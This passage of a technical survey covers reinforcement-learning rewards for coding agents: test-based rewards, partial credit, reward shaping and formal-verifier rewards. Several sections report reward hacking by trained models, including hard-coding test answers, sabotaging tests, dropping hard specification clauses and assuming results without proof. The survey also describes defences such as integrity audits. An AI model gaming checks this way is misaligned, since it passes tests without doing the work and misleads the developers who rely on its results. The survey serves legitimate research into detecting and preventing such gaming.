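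Working in a whole codebase is harder, since the agent has to find the relevant code before it can change it. Jain's *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (2026) describes two projects from 2025 that he worked on. One of them, R2E-Gym, is a large collection of bug-fixing tasks with tests that run automatically. At first, the team used the tests only to select a stronger model's successful attempts, which it then fine-tuned another model to imitate. The resulting agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

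DeepSWE was trained using only the reward, without the examples. The team started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that can reason at length before it acts, and trained it on 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, excluding any project that also appears in SWE-bench Verified. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final patch passed every selected test within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Each round covered 64 tasks with eight attempts each, so 512 working copies of real projects ran at once. After about 200 rounds, and six days on 64 GPUs, the agent solved 42.2% of issues in one attempt, up from about 23%.

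During training, an agent would sometimes find a correct patch by luck and then carry on with pointless edits and commands, and the reward reinforced all of it. Jain reports that this was the main cause of collapses in training. The team responded by ignoring any attempt that ran into a limit on length, steps or time, so that the model learned only from attempts it had decided to submit. In a trial on a smaller model, training collapsed without this rule and kept improving with it.

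Three variations on the recipe worked poorly. Two other task collections gave limited gains because the model often failed every attempt at a task, as expected from the calculation above. Training with the model's long reasoning switched off also achieved little. In the third variation, the team first fine-tuned the model on attempts by Claude, and improvement stopped after about 100 rounds. This is harder to explain, because the fine-tuning should have made successes more common.

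### What the starting model contributes

The theory of exploration covers learners that begin with no skill. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, summarizes earlier results on how long such a learner takes to reach a goal for the first time. If its initial estimates of future reward are too low, the time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates are optimistic and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially. Neither result is encouraging for writing programs, because a text of 100 tokens (word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible forms.

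In reinforcement-learning theory, an agent finds successful attempts by exploring, but a coding agent finds them mostly because of its pretraining. Suppose a fix takes 40 decisions, the agent gets each one right independently, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. At 90% accuracy per decision, the agent succeeds 1.5% of the time, and 11% of its groups of eight attempts contain a success. At 95%, it succeeds 13% of the time, and 67% of the groups contain one. Real agents recover from many mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but a modest improvement in the starting model can still turn a task the agent rarely learns from into one it usually learns from.

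The experimental evidence is indirect because these teams were mostly studying rewards. Li and colleagues trained three small models on the same 3,521 contest-style problems. After training, between 23% and 46% of attempts at new problems succeeded, depending on the starting model. Switching between all-or-nothing and partial-credit rewards changed that success rate by at most about two percentage points. In the one case they examined closely, the models trained with the two rewards had the same result, solvable or not, on 97% of the training problems.

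A model that starts out stronger doesn't necessarily gain more from training. Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,100 training tasks and Qwen3-Coder, a version already specialized for coding. On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose fixes span several files, 34.6% of attempts succeeded before training. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, 34.3% or 34.8% did, depending on how the team computed the advantage. Perhaps the model had already learned most of what it could from 1,100 tasks of that kind.

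### Partial credit and the best policy

Reward shaping, or partial credit for progress, can go wrong. In a well-known early experiment, a learner that earned extra reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state of the task. For a coding agent, the state could be the project's current files and Φ the share of tests they pass. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s' is then

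F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner values later rewards less.

The proof that this is safe is short. Add up the discounted extra rewards over an attempt that passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_T:

Σ_t γ^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. If the potential of a finished attempt is zero by convention, the total is −Φ(s_0). This depends only on where the attempt began, so every policy (way of choosing actions) gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. A lap on the bicycle now earns nothing, because the learner loses on the way out what it gains on the way in. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of extra reward may make a worse policy look best unless one knows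 more about the task.

Wiewiora proved that extra rewards of this kind have the same effect as changing a learner's initial estimates of future reward. He compared two learners that store such an estimate for every action in every state. One receives the extra rewards, and the other instead starts with Φ added to its estimates. Given the same experience, they make identical updates, and under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. GRPO stores no such estimates, so for language models this is only an analogy, but it suggests why a safe hint and a good pretrained model might help in similar ways. Wiewiora also warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning.

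Safe shaping doesn't help coding agents trained with plain GRPO, which gives each attempt a single total reward. The extra rewards add the same constant to every attempt at a task, so the advantages don't change and the model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Safe shaping can help only methods that assign credit to separate steps. Using partial credit to distinguish one failed attempt from another requires letting failed attempts keep some of it, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

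Rewarding partial proofs can favour a policy that never finishes a program. Suppose a program has ten proof obligations, and the reward is the share that the model proves. A cautious policy always proves nine and never the tenth, so it earns 0.9. A bolder policy rewrites the whole program and proves all ten obligations 80% of the time and none otherwise, so it earns 0.8 on average. Training therefore favours the cautious policy. If full success earns a bonus of 2, the cautious policy still earns 0.9, but the bolder one earns 0.8 × (1 + 2) = 2.4 on average, so training favours the bolder one.

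In general, if the bold policy succeeds with probability q and the bonus is β, it earns more than settling for nine tests out of ten when q(1 + β) exceeds 0.9. A bonus of 2 is enough if q is above 0.3. At q = 0.2 the bold policy earns only 0.6, so settling for nine is still better. Ma and colleagues use a bonus of 2 in their graded verifier reward, so an honest partial proof scores at most 1 and a complete one at least 2. This makes settling for a partial proof much less attractive but doesn't rule it out on very hard tasks.

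### Scores that only approximate the goal

Even a reward for passing every test is only a proxy, because people want working software and not just passed tests. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy. Write J_1(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and J_2(π) for its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π' such that

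J_1(π) < J_1(π') and J_2(π) > J_2(π')

Moving from π' to π would then raise the score but worsen the results. The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with all the small variations on it. On such a set, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, so any non-constant proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward can be hacked.

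Suppose there are three programs: a correct one, one that hard-codes the answers to the tests, and a broken one. The tests score them 1, 1 and 0, and their true values are 1, 0 and 0. The test scores tie the first two programs and the true values tie the last two, so they never rank any two programs in opposite orders. But a language model chooses its output at random, so its policy is a mixture of programs. A model that always hard-codes the answers scores 1 on the tests and has a true value of 0. An honest model that writes the correct program half the time and the broken one otherwise averages 0.5 on both. The hard-coding model therefore scores higher on the tests, although the honest model is better for the user.

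The original paper added that a safe and informative proxy always exists when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this claim by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they visit each state and take each action. With two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them ranks them either in the same order as the true reward or in the reverse order.

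In the finite case, some proxies that leave things out are safe and others are not. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. A reward for cleaning two of them is a safe proxy. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above both a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen together. Leaving things out is safe only if they matter no more, combined, than any single thing left in. A test suite rarely meets that standard, since it leaves out nearly all inputs.

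The theorem probably applies to coding agents, at least in spirit, but it was proved only for environments with finitely many states. It shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, not that training will find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the theorem's definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, since it also counts harmless cases as hacking, such as a policy that solves climate change but fails to wash the dishes. They conclude that people have to prevent hacking by restricting what the agent can do or how hard it optimizes.

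Teams that train coding agents restrict them in this way. Xu and colleagues cut off network access, and both they and the KwaiKAT team remove each project's version history. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, recommends filtering the commands an agent may run, partly to stop it from "winning" by sabotaging the tests. Each measure removes one known bad policy from the set, but hard-coding is still possible with all of them in place.

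### Partial credit from tests

The theorem applies more immediately to partial credit, which is itself a proxy for full success. The toy case above proves that this proxy is hackable, because the two rewards rank the cautious and the bold policy in opposite orders. When tests determine the reward, the natural form of partial credit is the pass rate, the share of tests that a program passes. Two groups have checked whether rewarding it does harm in practice.

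Rewarding the pass rate did little good on contest-style problems. Li and colleagues compared it with the all-or-nothing reward under controlled conditions, using two training methods and three starting models. In their main comparison, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but the share of attempts that succeeded ended almost level, at 40.9% against 40.6%. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward solved 57.6% of the problems, and the model trained on the pass rate solved 55.6%. Starting with the pass rate and then switching to all-or-nothing didn't clearly help either.

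To find out why, the researchers collected 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed but a known correct solution existed. They then measured whether one update from the pass-rate reward made that solution more likely. It did so only slightly, because the updates from different attempts in a group conflicted. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with the right method and a small bug scored lower. On 57% of the problems, the reward encouraged at least one attempt with an unpromising approach and discouraged at least one that was close to correct. Another language model classified the attempts, so the exact share is uncertain, but a high pass rate is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct.

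Xu and colleagues found that when agents working on whole projects were rewarded by pass rate, performance collapsed early in training. Most of a project's tests already pass before the agent starts, so doing nothing earns most of the reward. Among patches that changed the pass rate, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.7 times the average reward for making progress. As a result, 58% of the positive advantages went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, and training produced the same cautious policy as in the toy case.

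Their own method, CodeLift, weights the tests by how well they separate the current attempts. It groups tests that pass and fail on the same attempts, gives no weight to a group that every attempt passes, and gives more weight to groups that fewer distinct kinds of attempt pass. Suppose a project has 100 tests and the agent makes four attempts, all of which pass 97 of the tests. Two tests check a new feature, and the first two attempts pass both. One hard test passes only on the first attempt. The pass rates are 1, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97. CodeLift gives the two feature tests a combined weight of one third and the hard test two thirds, so the scores are 1, 0.33, 0 and 0. It also scores the project at points where the agent ran its own tests, so a good early edit can earn credit even if a later one spoils it. On average, 75% of the groups of attempts carried a signal, against 48% with the all-or-nothing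 reward.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, reward each step by the change in a potential that has two parts. One rises as the agent finds and opens the files that the real fix involves. The other rises as failing tests begin to pass and falls when working ones break. An agent that breaks a feature and then repairs it therefore gains nothing overall. To measure the second part, the team replays every edit in a second copy of the project and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working, which adds only about two seconds per attempt.

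Cui and colleagues do not subtract the potential at the end, and they pass some credit back to earlier steps, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't strictly cover their method. But the final potential is at most 0.25, compared with a reward of 1 for full success, so the incentive to settle for partial progress is small. When Cui and colleagues raised the weights on the potential, scores first improved and then fell.

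The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source | Before training | After all-or-nothing test reward | After graded test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, DeepSWE | about 23 | 42.2 | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeLift | 26.0 | 34.6 | 38.3 |
| Cui and colleagues, SWE-MILE | 53.6 | 58.2 | 63.8 |

In both comparisons, training with the carefully graded reward scored roughly four to six points higher than training with the all-or-nothing reward. Xu and colleagues used one fixed random seed for training, so some of their margin could be due to chance. Two simpler ways of grading tests did no better than all-or-nothing on this benchmark, though one of them nearly matched CodeLift on SWE-bench Pro. Grading seems to help only when it closely tracks real progress.

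These are all fairly small open models. Cui and colleagues list 96.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark, so the experiments are better evidence of which rewards work well in training than of what the best agents can do.

### Models that write the tests

If better tests make better rewards, a model could learn to write them. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write unit tests for a given program. Training penalized tests that crashed or expected the wrong output, and rewarded passing tests by the share of the program's branches (the alternative paths through the code) that they exercised. The model learned to write easy tests for typical inputs and neglected boundary cases. The last few branches were much harder to cover than the first ones, but each branch earned the same reward.

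The team replaced the coverage c, a number from 0 to 1, with

(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

where α controls how sharply the curve bends. With α = 3, for instance, going from 90% to full coverage is worth 0.27 instead of 0.1, while reaching 50% is worth only 0.18 instead of 0.5. This is the bonus for full success from the toy case in a smoother form. On one benchmark the model's tests were right considerably more often than those of GPT-4o-mini, a much larger model but an old one by now. Coverage is still a proxy, though. A test that runs every branch and then checks almost nothing would earn full marks.

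Jain's results show how much the quality of tests matters when they are used to choose between patches. His team trained a model by imitation to write ten tests for each issue, and used them to choose among 26 candidate patches from the R2E-Gym agent. This raised the share of solved issues from 34.4% to 43.7%. Perfect choices would have solved 64.4%, the share of issues with at least one correct candidate. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests separated the best correct patch from the best incorrect one. Many tests failed to reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct fix. Adding a second model that judged each attempt by reading it raised the share of solved issues to 51.0%.

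## Does training against a program verifier work?

Model-written tests are often wrong, and even correct tests cover only a few inputs. A program verifier avoids both problems once someone has supplied a good specification, so it could be a better source of reward. But the model has to write a complete proof as well as a correct program, so it earns the reward less often. Since 2025 several groups have trained models this way, and their experiments show that a verifier reward can make a model much better at writing verified programs. There is far less evidence that this training helps with ordinary programming.

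### Rewarding a model for writing specifications

An early attempt was *Re:Form* (2025), by the Veri-Code team at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The model receives a finished Dafny program and has to add the specification and the proof annotations, whereas most later work goes in the opposite direction. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 annotated programs to teach them Dafny's syntax, then trained them with GRPO on another 4,500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the annotations.

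At first the models earned a reward when their output compiled and when Dafny verified it. Dafny verified more and more of the outputs, but the specifications got worse because the models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove.

The team therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Write P and Q for the reference's preconditions and postconditions, and P′ and Q′ for the model's. Dafny has to prove two statements:

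- P ⇒ P′, so the model's version allows every input that the reference allows
- P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q), so on those inputs the model's version promises at least as much about the result

For example, a method that returns the absolute value of x might have the reference postcondition that the result is not negative and equals x or −x. If the model writes only that the result is not negative, the second check fails, because always returning 3 would satisfy the model's postcondition but not the reference. If the model adds that the result squared equals x squared, the check succeeds. With this extra reward, the quality of the specifications stopped falling, though a slightly smaller share of outputs verified.

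The largest model's output then passed verification on 14.0% of 300 harder programs, which the team had made by chaining together solutions to LeetCode problems. With fine-tuning alone, it passed on 8.3%, or 17 fewer programs. The method can reward strong specifications only for programs that already have a reference specification.

### A shortage of good tasks

Later experiments fix the specification in advance and train the model to write the code and the proof. Tan began with a 7-billion-parameter model and 618 Dafny versions of programming-contest problems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Much of that gain came from specification hacking, because many specifications were too weak or gave away the answer.

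Tan then used ratings by Claude Opus 4.5 to filter a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks, keeping the 1,149 rated as having faithful and non-trivial specifications. The same kind of training did badly on these tasks. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. With the easy rewards gone, the model rarely earned a reward it could learn from.

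In the next run, the model had up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, it received its last program and Dafny's error messages. A proof on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, on the second 0.75, and so on down to about 0.42 on the fourth. By the end of the run, the model produced verified programs for 31.1% of held-out tasks within four attempts.

Tan's abstract reports that the pass rate improved from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two figures come from different experiments. The 9.7% is the final average reward of the 7-billion-parameter model with one attempt. It includes partial credit for compiling, so the share of tasks that verified was probably lower. The 31.1% comes from a 30-billion-parameter model with four attempts. Tan acknowledges that the comparison is confounded. The larger model's results before and after training are a better measure of what training did. Its pass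 rate was 5.4% before training, 32.5% at its best and 31.1% at the end.

Part of that gain came from learning the output format. During training, the share of the model's answers on held-out tasks that were not in the required format fell from about 70% to 1–2%. The share that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, while the share of individual attempts that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%. The model hardly learned to repair a failed proof. In a sample of 320 logged sessions on held-out tasks, 90 ended in a verified program, and 87 of those had verified on the first attempt. In the training logs, the model later gave empty or nearly empty answers in about half of the sessions that began with a failure.

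Tan had only 919 tasks to train on, and GRPO learns nothing from those that the model always solves or always fails. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues had already tried to get around such shortages in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) by having a model invent the tasks. A proposer writes new specifications in Verus, and a solver tries to write programs that meet them. The solver's success rate on each task measures its difficulty, and the proposer gets examples labelled by difficulty when it writes the next batch. This is a form of self-play, which AlphaZero used to learn board games without human examples.

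Self-play is safer with a verifier than with tests. If a model writes both the problem and the tests, it can learn a wrong solution from a wrong test and carry the mistake into later rounds. Here, only solutions that provably meet their specifications enter the training data. Wilf and colleagues fine-tuned on the verified solutions instead of using GRPO because Verus sometimes fails to verify a correct program. GRPO would push the model away from such a program, whereas fine-tuning leaves it out.

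Training started from a model with 3 billion parameters and took about a day on one machine with eight GPUs. On MBPP, a benchmark of basic programming problems, 25.3% of attempts passed the verifier after self-play, compared with 11.0% after the same fine-tuning without invented tasks. On HumanEval, another set of short problems, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%. These are averages over five random seeds, which most work in this area doesn't report. The absolute rates are low, as expected from such a small model, but the invented tasks clearly helped.

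### Partial credit for a proof

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues published the most thorough of these experiments. They build two tasks from each verified program. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program without its proof annotations and has to write them. In code generation, it receives only the specification and has to write both the code and the proof. The model can repeatedly verify its program, run it, check it for rule violations and submit it within a limit of 20 turns, and its best submission counts.

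A failed proof still earns credit, through a measure that Ma and colleagues call the obligation ratio. For each category c of proof obligation, let N_c be the number that the task requires and e_c the number of failures that the verifier reports. Then

r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

The sums cover only the categories that the task uses, and w_c is the weight of category c. In code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. In annotation repair, invariants have a weight of 1, postconditions 0.5, and everything else 0.25. With equal weights in code generation, a program that compiled with trivial invariants but did not prove its postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition in a simple case.

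The environment fixes the counts N_c before the session starts. Otherwise the model could add easy obligations, such as the loop invariant `true`, and get credit for proving them.

Annotation repair also uses hidden probes, which are annotations from a reference proof that the model never sees. The environment inserts each probe into the model's program as a separate assertion, and the verifier checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. For linear search, one probe might be that no element before the current position equals the target. Ma and colleagues don't insert probes as extra loop invariants, because the verifier may assume a loop's invariants while it checks that each pass preserves them, so a probe would help to prove itself. They also drop every probe that the bare program already satisfies. On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, this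 removes about two thirds of the candidates and leaves most tasks with no probes. Probes therefore affect mainly the harder tasks, and none of the reported comparisons isolates their effect.

The last part of the reward is an integrity audit, which can overrule the verifier. It compares the submitted specification with the original clause by clause, and it searches for constructs that tell the verifier to accept something without proof. The full score is

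s = Ω − 1·[specification changed] − 3·[something assumed without proof] + 2·[honestly verified]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. This produces the following order.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumed something it had to prove | −2 or lower |

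The reward is higher for changing the specification than for submitting nothing, which looks odd when the reward is meant to discourage cheating. This probably does little harm, because an honest attempt never scores below 0.

### One score by hand

In one logged session, the model has to supply the annotations for a method that decides whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. The method keeps a running count of matches and sets a flag to true whenever the count is 1. The program has one postcondition (weight 0.5) and two hidden probes, and the logged scores are consistent with both probes counting as invariants (weight 1).

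1. The model's first submission includes the claim that the count never exceeds 1. This is false if the key occurs twice. Dafny reports one failed invariant and a failed postcondition, so the invariants earn (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and the postcondition earns 0. The ratio is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0)/1.5 = 0.33.
2. The model replaces that claim with the right one, that the flag is true exactly when the count is 1. Both probes now succeed, but Dafny still can't prove the postcondition. The ratio is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0)/1.5 = 0.67.
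3. After two more submissions, which spell out that the loop has reached the end of the array, the program verifies. The ratio is 1, and the bonus brings the score to 3.

The reward for this session is 3 because only the best submission counts. The two lower scores have no effect on training, though they would matter in a session that ended without a proof.

Suppose that eight sessions on this task all fail, six with a best score of 0.33 and two with 0.67. The model would learn nothing from a binary reward (1 for a verified program, 0 for anything else). With the graded reward, the mean is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.14. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the two better sessions get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if two had succeeded and six had failed under a binary reward. When every attempt fails, partial progress therefore moves the model as strongly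 as real success would. This helps if partial progress tends to lead to proofs, but it also means the weights need care.

### A frozen specialist

Models are usually better at writing code than at writing proofs. Ma and colleagues therefore first train a copy of the model to repair annotations, then freeze it. During code generation, the frozen copy replaces the annotations in each submission with its own. The environment scores both versions and keeps the better one, so bad annotations from the frozen copy don't lower the model's score.

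On DafnyBench, the specialist raised the verified rate from 88.7% to 93.5%, a gain of six of the 124 held-out tasks. It mostly finished proofs for programs that were already correct. At the smallest model size it made no difference because the specialist was too weak to help.

### What the reward achieved on DafnyBench

The largest model Ma and colleagues trained was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters. Each main run took about a week on 32 GPUs. The table gives the percentage of held-out DafnyBench tasks that verified with the specification intact.

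| Model | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| 35B model, untrained | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| After fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| After a binary verifier reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| After the graded verifier reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4 | 97.6 |

Fine-tuning made the model worse on both tasks. Ma and colleagues explain that a finished proof doesn't teach a model what to try after a failed attempt. The fine-tuning data consisted of complete single-turn solutions, but the evaluation allowed many turns. Training on successful sessions by a stronger model, as Jain's team did for bug fixing, might have worked better.

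In code generation, the model trained with the graded reward solved 28 more of the 124 tasks than the one trained with the binary reward. In annotation repair it solved two more of 129, which could easily be chance. Ma and colleagues say the binary reward does worse because it gives no signal when every attempt fails. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model performed almost equally well on both tasks. The binary reward removes both the partial credit and the penalties for cheating, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the gap.

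Annotation repair on SWE-Proof, a benchmark built from changes to real projects, would have been a harder test of the binary reward. The untrained model verified only 3.1% of tasks, and training with the graded reward raised this to 68.8%. Ma and colleagues call this their clearest evidence for partial credit, but they report no binary run on that benchmark, where the comparison would be most informative. Even with partial credit, the models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters never got above 3.4% on the same task, and all of them ended at 0%.

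Training taught the 35B model to recover from mistakes, which Tan's model rarely did. On SWE-Proof annotation repair, the share of sessions that failed at the first submission but still ended in a proof rose from 9.1% to 48.8%. Ma and colleagues gave their model more turns and let it call the verifier at any time, and either may explain the difference between the two models.

The way results were chosen favours the trained models. Ma and colleagues tested each run on the held-out tasks every five training steps and reported the best result, so a run of 110 to 185 steps had between 22 and 37 chances to score well by luck. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of tasks. With about 125 tasks and a true rate of 75%, the standard error of a single test is nearly four percentage points. Luck could therefore explain part of the 9-point gain in annotation repair,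 but the 27-point gain in code generation is too large to be luck alone. The models trained with rival rewards had the same advantage, so comparing the rewards with each other is fairer than comparing a trained model with the untrained one.

Training against a verifier brought a fairly small open model level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on code generation. Sonnet 4.6 and the other Claude model tested were still well ahead at annotation repair, and Anthropic has since replaced both. Anthropic has not disclosed how much verifier feedback it used in training them. If it used little, their scores support the view that general progress in models will bring similar gains without verifier training.

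### Proving a model of the change

DafnyBench programs are short. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of a coding agent. For each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, it provides a formal specification, a small program that models the fix, and a proof that the program meets the specification. The median specification is 117 lines long, compared with 16 for DafnyBench.

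In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cuts off part of a histogram because it computes the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the limits to fit tightly around all the points. The model program loops through a list of points and widens the limits where necessary. The real fix also relies on an existing Matplotlib function that selects the points. Verifying that function and everything it calls would be impractical, so the benchmark assumes, as an axiom, what the function returns in one of its modes.

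For each task, the model of the fixed code must verify, and the model of the buggy code must fail verification. Small deliberate errors in the fixed version should also make the proof fail. The team also runs the model program and the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs to compare their results, and uses other language models to search for counterexamples.

A proof guarantees a working patch only if the patch behaves the same way as the model program. Ma and colleagues state this as an assumption of their main claim because no verifier can check it. The patch and the model program are written in different forms, and only the patch is part of Matplotlib.

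The most striking result of the training experiment, a verified rate of 100% on SWE-Proof code generation, is therefore a result about model programs. It also seems to rest on fewer than the 109 code-generation tasks in the held-out set. The reported rates are 56.3% before training, 87.5% without the specialist and 100% with it. After rounding, all three match multiples of 1/32, but the first two don't match any whole number of tasks out of 109. If the test used 32 tasks, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 91%.

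### From proofs to working patches

Ma and colleagues then asked the trained model for a patch to the real project, in addition to the proven model program. The model received the issue report, the specification and a command line in a copy of the project. On hidden tests, the patch earned credit for each target test it fixed, lost credit for breaking others and got a bonus of 3 for a complete fix. The table shows results on the 109 held-out issues, on which the team tested the model eight times during training.

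| Run | First test | Best test | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved, with specialist (%) | 59.6 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Issues resolved, without specialist (%) | 62.4 | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| Model programs verified, with specialist (%) | 76.1 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Model programs verified, without specialist (%) | 84.4 | 89.9 | 89.9 |

With the specialist, the number of issues the model resolved rose fairly steadily from 65 to 79. Without it, the model resolved one more issue in the last test than in the first. Reporting the best test instead would make that run appear to improve by more than six points, so the choice of checkpoint can matter a lot.

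The run with the specialist started from a model trained in the same way as the one that had verified 100% of its tasks, but the starting model verified only 76.1% on this first test. The job was harder because the model now also had to explore a project and write a patch, and the set of tasks was probably larger.

These results don't show that learning to prove made the model better at fixing bugs, because the hidden tests were part of the reward and training on tests alone also improves bug fixing. However, the run without the specialist had the same test reward and hardly improved, which is evidence that the test reward alone doesn't explain the improvement. Perhaps the specialist's help with proofs left the model more turns to work on the patch. There was only one run of each kind, and no run rewarded passing the tests without also asking for a proof.

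The specification itself may be what helps. In SWE-Proof, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of issues without a formal specification and 95.1% when given the correct one. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one. The correct specifications describe the required behaviour far more precisely than an issue report does, because the system that wrote them had seen the real fix and the hidden tests. The researchers checked that the specifications don't reveal the fix. An agent working on an ordinary project wouldn't have them.

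### Does the skill carry over?

Ma and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval in three languages, using versions of the benchmark that were not in the training data. In Dafny, which the model was trained on, code generation improved from 67.9% to 92.4%. In Nagini, it improved from 40.7% to 54.4% for the model trained on SWE-Proof, though this improvement could be due to chance.

Verus, a verifier for Rust, was the harder test because training had included neither. The model trained on Dafny solved 34 of the 93 Verus tasks (36.6%), up from 16 (17.2%) before training. Annotation repair in Verus improved only from 9.5% to 13.1%, which could be due to chance. So some of the skill transfers, though the model struggled with the unfamiliar language. In code generation, 70.4% of its turns contained no action that the environment could carry out, up from 51.0% before training, and it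 used up all its turns in 91% of sessions. When it did produce a well-formed program, it succeeded much more often than before.

Some of the improvement across the three languages came from the models learning to use the environment better. The untrained model submitted nothing in 2–13% of its sessions, depending on the test, while the trained models always submitted something.

Several companies expect training to transfer further, from mathematics to code. Harmonic built its prover Aristotle for mathematics and then ran it on *Verina* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, the system proved that 160 of the programs meet their specifications and found counterexamples for another 23, settling 96.8% of the tasks. Axiom, another maths start-up, reported high scores on a code-verification benchmark with a system that had learned from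 mathematical proofs, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). In an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026), its chief executive put the score at 187 of the 189 tasks in *Verina*, a figure Axiom had not officially published.

If Harmonic's 23 counterexamples are right, at most 166 of the original statements are provable. In that case, Axiom's figure must count counterexamples as successes or refer to a corrected version of the benchmark. Harmonic's test, and apparently Axiom's, supplied the program and the specification, so the system only had to find the proof, which is the part of the job most like mathematics.

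These scores also do not show that training on mathematics was the cause. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) compared several systems at writing proofs for *Verina* and for CLEVER, a similar Lean benchmark. On the tasks whose statements were sound, agents built on Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool, did best, and Aristotle came close behind. Specialized models that write a whole proof at once did far worse. The paper also tested three general-purpose agents on CLEVER's full task, which includes writing the specification. The best agent solved 59 of the 161 problems by the benchmark's own criterion, whereas only one was solved in the original 2025 evaluation. Progress in general coding agents seems to explain these scores at least as well as transfer from mathematics does.

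The patch experiment is the nearest evidence for ordinary code, which comes without a specification, but the agent in that experiment had one. Tan, Wilf and colleagues tested their models only on verified programming, as did the Veri-Code team. Learning to prove programs correct might make a model more careful about boundary cases, or it might only teach the model the quirks of a particular verifier.

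### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment is fairly simple. A team would train separate copies of one starting model on a set of real issues with specifications, using hidden tests alone, a verifier alone, or both. Every copy would get the same amount of computation and the same prompts, including the specification, so that the wording of the task couldn't explain a difference. The team would choose checkpoints on a separate set of issues, then compare the copies on new issues with no specification.

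It would also need more issues than SWE-Proof holds out. With 109 issues and one attempt at each, a standard comparison of two success rates near 70% would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly 1,300 issues for each model, or fewer if the team made several attempts at each issue and compared the models issue by issue. Several training runs per reward would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

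If the copy trained with both rewards fixed clearly more of the new issues than the copy trained on tests alone, the verifier reward would be worth adding even for software that nobody intends to verify. If the two copies fixed about as many, a verifier reward would still be a good way to train agents for verified software, but teams building ordinary software could leave it out.

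## Do program-synthesis methods make agents better at verified code?

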